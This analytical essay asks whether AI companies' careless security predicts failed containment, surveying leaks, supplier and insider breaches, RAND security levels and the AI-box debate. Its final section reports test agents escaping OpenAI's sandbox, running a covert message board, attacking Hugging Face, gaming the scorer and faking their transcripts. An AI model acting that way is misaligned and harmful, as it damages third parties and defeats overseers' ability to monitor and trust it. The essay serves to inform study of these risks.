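# Does careless early security predict how frontier AI will be handled later?

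## The argument from careless security to failed containment

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models of their time, have had some embarrassing computer security failures. In the best known, in July 2026, models under test at OpenAI got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Some people who work on the dangers of AI argue from failures like these that a company that handles security carelessly now will fail to contain far more capable systems later, when failure could do much more harm. They may be right, but the argument has several parts, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

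Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI, make one of the bluntest versions of this argument. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their answer to the question "Can developers just keep the AI in a box?" begins "They won't." They point mostly to developers' habits. Developers withhold internet access from models during training but train them on computers that are online, although "humanity has a terrible track record of cybersecurity". They let models run arbitrary code, and the limits on that code regularly fail. Smaller firms connect each new model to every tool they can find. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute all of these practices to commercial incentives. A model that can read a customer's email and browse the web earns more than one that cannot, and a company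 that held back would lose out to a more reckless competitor.

The argument's example of a terrible track record is the compromise of American telecommunications networks, which has little to do with AI companies. Its evidence for failing limits is two papers from 2024, one on OpenAI's GPT-4 and one that found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 software frameworks built around language models. So the premise is partly about how people in general secure computers. That makes it more believable but less informative, since a fault that nearly everyone shares is weak evidence about AI companies in particular.

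*Look at Them, Dancing*, a newsletter essay from August 2026, offers two readings of that summer's incidents. The first is that even rich organisations full of clever people who have worried about AI for years cannot contain their own models. The second, more mundane reading is that the companies are just bad at cybersecurity. The essay compares them to people handling live Ebola in a kitchen. Proper laboratories know how to handle Ebola, and perhaps security professionals could teach AI researchers to run a secure test environment. As evidence for the second reading, the essay notes that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, raised an alert within about 12 hours of the end of a test that had gone wrong, while OpenAI took about a week to discover what its models had done. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the institute had given its models internet access on purpose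 and so its staff had good reason to check where they had been.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, makes a more measured case for the same reading. It argues that containment is a discipline any organisation can practise on its own infrastructure, whether or not it owns a frontier model. O'Brien (2026), in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, also attributes the breakouts to flawed evaluations rather than rogue models.

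Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, disagrees in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*. She calls it an open secret that developers had long expected such an incident and that the best engineers "still don't know how to prevent it". The two sides are partly discussing different problems. Toner is talking about the whole event, including the tendency of models to cheat at their tasks, which no company has managed to train away. Those who describe a fixable fault are talking about containment. A company could get containment right and still have models that try to get around it.

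The security technologist Bruce Schneier calls the July escape a "major security failure" in Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), but he argues that attempts at control are futile because cheaper and openly released models can do much the same. He concludes that governments should make sure defenders have the best AI. If he is right, how careful a few American companies are matters less than either camp supposes.

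### Keeping thieves out and models in

This dispute mixes two different jobs, outward security and containment. Outward security means keeping intruders, spies and thieves away from a company's models and secrets. Containment means keeping an AI model from reaching systems its developers did not mean it to reach.

A thief would most want the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever copies them has the model. The research organisation RAND (2024) explains the attraction by comparing costs. Training GPT-4 reportedly took $78 million of computing, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. A thief avoids almost all of the training expense, along with the monitoring and restrictions that the maker puts around its own copy. Companies can also lose technical know-how, some of which can leak through one brief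 conversation or a glimpse of a screen, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026).

Models are usually contained in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to confine the effects of their actions. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI describes its sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud. They carry out a model's actions, such as editing a presentation, while restricting what code the model can run and whether its actions affect anything outside the sandbox.

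RAND's five security levels are a common scale for outward security. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, industry and the AI companies, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and defined each level by the kind of attacker that a system at that level could probably withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably withstand | Examples of what it takes |
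|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers and untargeted "spray and pray" attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Storing weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Interfaces that hinder copying, two independent layers of security |
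| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, which can run over 100 of them a year | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The Security Level 5 Taskforce, at the Institute for Security and Technology, is now trying to turn that level into a usable standard. The scale measures protection against the theft of weights, not how well a sandbox contains a model, though some measures would help with both. SL4, for instance, includes strict lists of permitted software, "especially for sandboxes".

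### The AI-box debate

Containment has its own, older literature, which began by considering a far more capable AI. In 2002, Yudkowsky presented the problem as a dialogue. One speaker proposes sealing an AI in hardware with a single text channel to its programmer. The other replies that an AI smarter than any human would talk the programmer into releasing it. Yudkowsky devised a game to test this claim. One player plays the AI and the other the gatekeeper, and they type to each other in private for at least two hours. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets it out, and is not allowed to offer real-world bribes.

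Yudkowsky played the role of the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and against David McFadzean that July, and the book's website carries his account of winning such a game. Both players keep the conversation secret, so outsiders cannot examine what changed the gatekeeper's mind. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Others have played since, and one wrote an account titled *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

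Researchers studied the problem under the names boxing, confinement and containment, which *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) treats as synonyms. Many were pessimistic. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a survey, quotes a "general consensus" that confinement is impossible to maintain, along with the philosopher David Chalmers's remark that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless". The survey also covers a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm humans. The proof concerns all possible programs, so it doesn't settle how well a particular box will hold a particular model.

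Yudkowsky and Soares make a point close to Chalmers's "pointless" in the second half of their answer, headed "It wouldn't work if they did." They write that an AI whose computers are buried in a dozen metres of concrete is safe but useless. If it may talk to one person, Alice, who uses its advice to build technology she does not fully understand, they argue that it can act on the world through her. This argument does not depend on carelessness, because a scrupulous company would face the same problem. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the same site, they go further and say they do not think any team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. Proof that AI companies will become superb at security would therefore refute "They won't" but not the rest of their case.

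*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) argued for less burdensome containment measures, even if they were less perfect, because those available at the time looked too burdensome for any project with competitors. It also argued for developing them early, while developers could still fit them into their systems without needing them to work perfectly on the first try. This argument assumed that developers would adopt containment if the burden was small enough. The carelessness of 2026 is much more relevant to that assumption than to whether any containment system could hold a superintelligence.

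### Persistence, transfer and timing

The argument from careless security today to failed containment later requires three conditions. Persistence means the carelessness continues even after the first serious failures. Transfer means a company weak at outward security will also be weak at containment. Timing means any improvement comes too late for the models that needed it.

The inference depends on transfer, because without it poor security around the weights would be no evidence about the sandbox. Persistence and timing are more like alternatives, since a company that never improves is certain to be late. Timing matters separately when companies improve, but slowly.

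Yudkowsky and Soares argue that cutting corners need not hurt a business. They write that even companies that have paid massive settlements and damaged their brands are not obviously less competitive for having a culture that encourages it. If so, we can't count on the market to weed out careless companies, though the survivors may still become more careful. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a reason to expect change. He has come to think that most people won't accept that an obvious problem is going to happen until it does. He finds this depressing but also slightly hopeful, because people pay attention once the problem starts, which gives them "a few extra chances". Those chances depend on warning shots, failures serious enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from. OpenAI called its own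 July incident a warning shot. Alexander expects no warning shots from a real superintelligence, because it would try to make sure that nobody got one.

A company's security against theft is some evidence of how well it will contain its models, since the same managers, budgets and habits are behind both. The incentives differ, though. Weights are a company's own property, and RAND notes that there has always been a commercial motive to protect them, whereas an escaped model may harm someone else. A company that fails to protect its own property will probably also fail to protect other people, so weak security against theft is a bad sign for containment. Strong security is a much less reliable sign of good containment, because self-interest alone could explain it.

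The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* makes the timing claim in one sentence: "By default, capabilities will outrun attempts to improve model security." Today's carelessness cannot settle this claim, because it compares how fast capabilities and security improve. Testing it would require knowing how long organisations take to improve security after a failure and how much more capable models become in the meantime.

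### What a careless start is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule offers a way of asking how far early carelessness supports persistence. In the odds form that MIT OpenCourseWare teaches, it reads:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{Bayes factor} \times \text{prior odds}$$

The prior odds describe how likely a hypothesis looked before the evidence, and the posterior odds describe how likely it looks afterwards. The Bayes factor is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a Bayes factor of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

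The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Divide new technologies into those that eventually reach security maturity, so that sound practice becomes routine and stops depending on luck or individual effort, and those that never do. Someone with no view either way gives even odds, 1 to 1, that a given technology will never mature. Suppose that 100% of the technologies that never mature begin carelessly, and that 90% of those that later mature begin carelessly as well. After seeing a careless start, the odds become:

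$$\frac{1.0}{0.9} \times 1 \approx 1.11$$

Odds of 1.11 to 1 are a probability of about 53%. The evidence of early carelessness has raised the estimate by only three percentage points, because nearly all technologies begin with careless security, including those that become safe. If only half of the successes had begun that way, the same evidence would have raised the probability to 67%. So the inference depends heavily on what share of the technologies that became safe began with careless security.

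Now add a shock, meaning an incident or revelation serious enough to make organisations change their security practice, and suppose that the same kind of failure happens again afterwards. Let the probability of such a repeat be 0.6 for technologies that never mature and 0.2 for those that do:

$$\frac{0.6}{0.2} \times 1.11 \approx 3.33$$

The probability that the technology never matures is now about 77%. If the failure had not recurred, the factor would have been 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and the probability would have dropped to about 36%. With these numbers, the response to failure is far stronger evidence than the starting level, because the two groups start out much the same but respond differently.

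The starting estimate still matters a good deal. Given the same two pieces of evidence, a person who began at 20% ends at 45%, and one who began at 80% ends at 93%. The word "never" also doesn't account for timing, so a technology that matures in thirty years counts as a success in this calculation, however many disasters happen first. The harm done by the first failure is also a poor proxy for the response to it. Alexander mocks the idea that a mild first incident should reassure anyone, comparing it to a town that hears a hurricane warning, gets light rain from the outermost cloud and concludes that the storm isn't so bad.

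### Lessons from two decades of security work

The figure of 0.2 is somewhat doubtful, because people in fields that did improve also repeated their mistakes. *Security Mindset*, a 2022 list of lessons for people working on AI, gives an example. It was written under the name elspood by a security engineer who has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000. Year after year, elspood tested one organisation's systems and found the same fault, a cross-site scripting hole, which lets an attacker plant code that runs in other visitors' browsers. Each time, the organisation wrote a more elaborate filter against the particular attack in the latest report. The right fix was to encode whatever the page displayed so that browsers would not treat it as code. Elspood says the whole industry took a long time, and many failed attempts, to understand this.

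If repeats are that common on the road to maturity, 0.2 is too low. With 0.5 instead, the second Bayes factor falls from 3 to 1.2, and the final probability is 57%. A repeat alone is then weak evidence. It helps more to know whether a company patched only the last hole or removed the whole class of holes. elspood has seen a whole class removed. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, disappeared from web applications once programmers no longer managed memory themselves. elspood was able to find a similar scalable remedy, which makes it impossible for a developer to introduce the fault, for roughly 80% of web vulnerabilities.

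In elspood's experience, such remedies depend on support from an organisation's leaders, which was the "single most reliable predictor" of its rate of security defects. By support, elspood means incentives. One employer threatened to dismiss any developer who closed a security defect without fixing it. More often the incentives are weak, because a breach is an externality, meaning that the harm from someone's decision falls on others. The retailer TJX paid millions of dollars in fines after one of the largest data breaches in history, but its share price soon recovered.

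These are one practitioner's recollections, with no defect counts behind them, but they are consistent with the arithmetic. In elspood's experience, the predictor was how an organisation rewards and punishes people. That can change, and a careless start is a poor guide to it. Elspood is much more pessimistic about AI. Web developers could survive getting cross-site scripting wrong for years, but researchers trying to make AI safe will probably see few real examples of each kind of failure, and the first may be fatal. Elspood adds that even decades of practice have not made software secure. If million-dollar rewards were offered for finding flaws in substantial programs, hardly any program would go a year without a payout.

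One objection to elspood's list, and to the whole argument from carelessness, is that people notice security failures, which make the news, and overlook successes, such as a sandbox that held. Experts also lose little by warning of an attack that never comes, but look foolish if they dismiss one that does. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that the asymmetry is also logical, because observation can show that a system is insecure but never that an arbitrary system is secure. Nobody can therefore refute the claim that a given precaution is necessary, so such claims accumulate without correction. For AI companies, this means that a count of escapes tells us little without the number of test runs in which nothing got out.

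Failures also go unseen, which weakens the objection. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic's models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed tests as early as April 2026, and the company found out only when the Hugging Face news in July prompted it to review its records. The public record omits both kinds of event, and no one knows which omission is larger. The episode also shows how easily the second step of the Bayesian example could go wrong. A failure discovered after a shock may have happened before it, as the earliest of Anthropic's did, in which case it is not evidence of how the company responds. Only failures that occur after the company has had time to change its practice can triple the odds.

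## How well AI companies protect their models and secrets

Since 2023, AI companies have exposed source code, chat logs, salary details, staff discussions and plans for unreleased models. As far as outsiders know, they have hardly ever lost the weights of a model they meant to keep private. There is plenty of evidence that these companies are careless with ordinary business data, but much less about how well they protect model weights, which a thief would want most.

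In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, in what became the best-known loss of model weights. Nobody had to break into Meta, because it had already sent the files to outsiders and relied on them not to pass them on. Meta defended its policy of sharing models with researchers, and that July it let almost anyone download the successor, Llama 2. The leak is good evidence that weights don't stay secret once many outsiders hold them, but poor evidence about how Meta guards a model it keeps to itself.

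In 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's latest technology and took details of its designs, as Carrier Management (2024) relayed from the New York Times. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The reporting does not explain how the hacker got into the forum. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but the public found out only in July 2024. OpenAI did not inform law enforcement, because of the breach's limited scope, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*. Nobody seems to have tied the hacker to a foreign government. Even so, the breach alarmed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, and he sent the board a memo about the company's security, Fortune (2024) reported.

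### Ordinary slips

In January 2025 the cloud security firm Wiz began examining DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and "within minutes" found a database that anyone could open without a password. Fortune (2025) reported that visitors could read users' chats and take full control of the database. CyberInsider reported that it also held API keys, which programs use like passwords, and logs going back to 6 January. The database may therefore have been open for about three weeks. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch.

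Anthropic made a similar mistake in March 2026. The content management system (CMS) it used to publish its website made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private, and close to 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone who knew how to request them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that they included a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, then the most capable model Anthropic had trained, and details of a retreat for European chief executives. According to Quartz, Nolan, a Fortune journalist, had found the files herself. Anthropic fixed the problem after Fortune told the company about it. It blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and described the files as early drafts that had nothing to do with its core infrastructure. It is unclear how long the files had been public.

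Five days later, Fortune reported another Anthropic leak. The company had apparently uploaded the source code of Claude Code, its popular programming tool, to a site where developers share software, when it meant to upload only the finished version. About 500,000 lines became public. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that no model weights leaked, but that competitors could study the software that connects the model to other tools. Anthropic called it a "release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and promised measures to prevent another leak.

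An early version of the same tool had exposed its code in a similar way 13 months earlier, in February 2025. The repeat should count for more than the original mistake. Roy Paz, a security researcher whom Fortune consulted, thought someone had bypassed the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this. If Anthropic is right, the normal safeguards failed to stop the release of half a million lines of code.

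Still, companies with much older security departments make these mistakes too. Nolan points out that Apple revealed the names of new iPhones through its own website in 2018 and left the code of its redesigned App Store readable in 2025, and that Google has left internal documents at public addresses. A badly configured website is weak evidence about the security of the servers that hold a company's weights, because different people probably run those servers under stricter rules. But the AI companies' mistakes do show that their checks on routine publishing were unreliable, even while they were warning the world about the power of their unreleased models.

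### Failures at suppliers

Anthropic announced Mythos publicly in April 2026 but gave only about 40 companies access, so that they could strengthen their security before a wider release. A handful of people in a private Discord chat began using it the same day. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that one member was a contractor for Anthropic, which gave the group a way in. They then guessed where the model was located, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

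Tom's Hardware reports that Mercor's breach came through LiteLLM, another supplier, and that LiteLLM's breach allegedly stemmed from fake security credentials from a company called Delve. If that account is right, Anthropic's control over its most restricted model depended partly on the honesty of Delve, a supplier three steps away.

The group was still using Mythos, though apparently not for cyberattacks, when Bloomberg reported on it about two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any impact on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also assumed that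 China had gained access, but this was a guess.

There is no sign that anyone copied Mythos's weights. The intruders could use the model, but Anthropic could in principle cut off their access, which it could not do if they had a copy. Still, Anthropic had restricted Mythos because of what people might do with it, so unauthorised use is a large part of the danger. The case is therefore a serious failure of access control, even though it would score very low on a scale that measures only theft of weights.

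In October 2026 Cathedral, a startup founded only months earlier by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems, again through suppliers. It was working under an Anthropic programme that invites outsiders to look for security holes. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in through other companies' software for sales, HR, IT and administration. They reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

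Anthropic replied that Cathedral had reached a limited set of systems and never touched source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. It also said that Cathedral had first tried for days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). The 12 hours apparently cover only the route that worked.

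Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how much this matters, and both have a commercial interest in the answer. Cathedral, which sells AI security tools, called its findings a wake-up call for American companies. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of breaking the programme's rules. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. An unnamed US official worried that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could get in, China might soon do so too.

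Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's draft at the Washington Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but he noted that every company struggles with outside applications connected to its systems. His comments appear in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Post's story. According to that account, Anthropic also told federal officials about the intrusion and disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed a fix.

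If Anthropic's account is accurate, the failures were in its suppliers' software, not its own. That fits the idea that AI companies protect their core systems better than peripheral ones, which is where attackers often start. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey gives two examples from outside AI development. Chinese spies stole designs for the F-35 fighter by breaking into the less secure contractors and working their way to others. In 2022 Lapsus$, a hacking group that he describes as not far from a bunch of teenagers, tricked its way into the chipmaker Nvidia, moved through the network, and took source code and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees. The Slack messages about Anthropic's models may also have contained valuable know-how.

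### Insiders

An insider can bypass most of the defences that stop an outsider. In March 2024, the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with two companies in China (Fortune, 2024). The grand jury alleged that Ding had uploaded more than 500 confidential files between May 2022 and May 2023, according to CDO Magazine's *US-Based Google Engineer Arrested for Stealing AI Secrets for Chinese Firms*. If the allegation is true, the copying went on for a year at a company with far more security experience than any AI startup.

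OpenAI appears to have detected its own case much faster. Prosecutors say that around 28 September 2026 an engineer hid an audio recorder behind the television in an executive conference room. OpenAI staff found it on 30 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). The company then put a camera in the room, which filmed the engineer checking behind the television, and the authorities arrested the engineer on 9 October.

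ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had fired the engineer and had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The defence has asked the public to withhold judgment, according to Bot Mutiny.

Two days is quick, but the room had no camera when the device went in, and security footage later showed the engineer near it about half a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it. RAND lists disgruntled employees among the attackers that a company at SL3 should withstand, so an employee trying to copy weights would directly test that level. Neither of these cases is known to have involved such an attempt. They are better evidence of how well companies protect know-how, which a person can take without touching a server.

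### Estimates of the companies' security levels

Jeffrey runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and used to work on Anthropic's security team. In a February 2024 talk, he gave an "informed guess" that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. He thought they could hold off most opportunistic attackers but were not fully secure against well-resourced criminals, and were "definitely not" secure against a top state that made them a priority. He expected states had already stolen weights or other important secrets.

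This was a guess from experience, not an audit result. He had left Anthropic in 2022, and he drew partly on conversations with the people who wrote RAND's report. He also said companies probably differed quite a bit, which a single range for all of them hides.

The guess is now almost three years old, and it's hard to know which way to adjust it. Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by the time of the talk, and the company planned to double it. Such growth probably moves a company up the scale. But AI has also made attackers more capable, so a company that had kept the same defences since 2024 would now rank lower.

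Cathedral's failed attempts on Anthropic's own software are a small piece of newer evidence. A startup with $160 million in funding and a fleet of AI agents is a fairly serious opponent, closer to the criminal groups of SL3 than to an amateur. However, Cathedral worked under the rules of Anthropic's programme, the account of its failures comes from Anthropic, and it isn't clear that Cathedral ever went after the weights. SL2 to SL3 still seems a reasonable guess for the leading companies, with wide uncertainty in both directions. The evidence that nobody has reached SL5 is much stronger, since RAND considered it impossible in 2024 and specialists are still working out what it would require.

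The companies' published safety frameworks give graders firmer evidence, because anyone can read them. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that 12 companies had published or updated such frameworks in 2025 and that most risk management was still voluntary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

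These scores are low, though the standard is demanding. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so much of the shortfall is in measures that some competitor had already promised. The median was 21% in the part of the assessment that includes information security and safeguards against misuse. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

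All of this measures what companies promise, and as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a company's practice may not match its documents. The scores would not distinguish a company with excellent security and a vague policy from one with a detailed policy that its engineers ignore.

### What outsiders do not see

Anthropic has both the highest of those grades and the most incidents described here. It may look worse than its competitors because it is more open, but openness explains less than one might expect. Other people broke the news of Anthropic's leaks, as they did with the other companies' leaks.

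| Incident | Who found it, and how soon | Who first told the public |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA weights, 2023 | Anyone could see the link, about a week after release | An anonymous poster on 4chan |
| OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | OpenAI knew by April 2023; time to discovery unclear | The New York Times, in July 2024 |
| Google's trade secrets, 2022–23 | Finder unclear; the alleged uploads lasted a year | US Justice Department |
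| DeepSeek's database, 2025 | Wiz, possibly after about three weeks | Wiz |
| Anthropic's website files, 2026 | A Fortune reporter; length of exposure unclear | Fortune |
| Claude Code's source, 2026 | Finder and length of exposure unclear | A post on X |
| Access to Mythos, 2026 | Finder unclear; access had lasted about two weeks | Bloomberg |
| Anthropic's business systems, 2026 | Anthropic noticed part of it and ended access the same day | Cathedral, through the Washington Post |
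| Recorder at OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI staff, after about two days | US Justice Department |

Press attention probably explains some of Anthropic's incident count, since reporters have more reason to examine a famous company's website than an obscure one's. Counting incidents is a bad way to rank companies because the count can miss intrusions that a company keeps quiet or never notices. OpenAI kept the forum intrusion quiet for about 15 months, and its public record looked better than its actual one during that time.

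Companies sometimes volunteer information about attacks on them. For example, in October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that a suspected China-based group had emailed malware to its staff, and that its security controls had blocked the emails before they reached corporate inboxes (Fortune, 2024). This is one of the few defensive successes on record.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three real organisations. It discovered the break-ins when it reviewed its test records in July. Two of the organisations told Anthropic they had not noticed the intrusions, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic urged other companies to do similar reviews. A competitor that declined would have had nothing to report and would have seemed safer.

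Jeffrey argues that most attacks by states go undetected. His evidence is that most of the names on leaked target lists from the US National Security Agency never appear in public reports of breaches. If he is right, the lack of known thefts of model weights is only weak evidence that the weights are safe, since the thieves with the strongest reasons to take them are also among the best at avoiding detection.

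## How models got out of test environments

Outsiders know much more about failures of containment than about thefts of model weights. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all published accounts of models that had attacked outside systems or people during tests. All three were measuring how well models can hack. They had switched off some of the safeguards in customers' versions, because testers learn little about a model's skill if it refuses to attack anything. Containment therefore depended mostly on the test environment, which was not secure enough in any of these cases.

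### Ten weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks for agents. An agent is a copy of a model that works through many steps on its own. In each task, the agent is given a specified weakness in a piece of software and must use it to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but it let them download software packages from an internal server, Artifactory. The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and using its internet connection to reach other systems.

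The problem began in training, weeks before the ExploitGym runs that caused the damage. On 12 May an agent could not get a file it needed, so it left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. On 26 May agents first used Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed both disallowed internet access and an agent using the message board. The company made its first public disclosure eight weeks later.

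A better chance to stop it came a month later. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gave themselves administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a security tool flagged a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to the test and worked out that agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. Even so, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. This looks like the worst of the lapses, because the responders largely understood what was happening. OpenAI describes the decision in the body of its technical report but omits it from the report's table of key events and from the timeline in its blog post.

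The agents' traffic then overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken full control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and told Artifactory's maker, JFrog, about the flaw. OpenAI admits that the leaders of this response did not know about the message board or see the significance of agents communicating with each other. Colleagues had seen the board in May, and the on-call responders had identified it eight days earlier. The leaders treated the episode as a server break-in, and the tests resumed on 7 July. In late August OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had handled these early signs.

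The repair held for less than two days. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. They looked for material about ExploitGym on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. By 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. They went from one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours, and they copied four private code repositories and some private data.

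Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company reported an attack by autonomous agents but could not identify the model behind them. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July another alert, about unusual use of Artifactory credentials, led OpenAI to stop the tests. On 20 July its staff contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials they had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. The programmer Simon Willison points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that this is how OpenAI discovered it was responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, ten weeks after the first message.

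OpenAI's staff or tools noticed something wrong in late May and on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but only the last discovery made the company stop for good. So more alarms might not have helped.

OpenAI had programs that scanned a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. It estimates that the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But that version benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved its ability to spot exactly this kind of behaviour. A page also only helps if the person who receives it stops the run, which the on-call staff had declined to do in June.

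### Impossible tasks and collective cheating

OpenAI also let three outside investigators spend six days at its offices. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents were on the message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

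OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never found the board. But of the 533 agents that had been using it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning.

Many of the agents had come to the board from tasks they could not do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI's training had made this worse by giving some agents credit for answers they got by tampering with their surroundings.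 The model that led the attack probed its surroundings more often as training went on. Because the agents rarely gave up, taking impossible tasks out of the test would have removed much of the pressure to cheat.

The agents also didn't need to attack Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate correct flags without doing the tasks. But some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted those flags and passed. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked.

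Agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts investigators examined contain faked results, all apparently small trials. In the cases they saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer, not people. But staff rely on the same transcripts to reconstruct incidents, so more sophisticated falsification would make investigations less reliable.

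The investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact anything that was not public. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read some 1,300 very long transcripts. That model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

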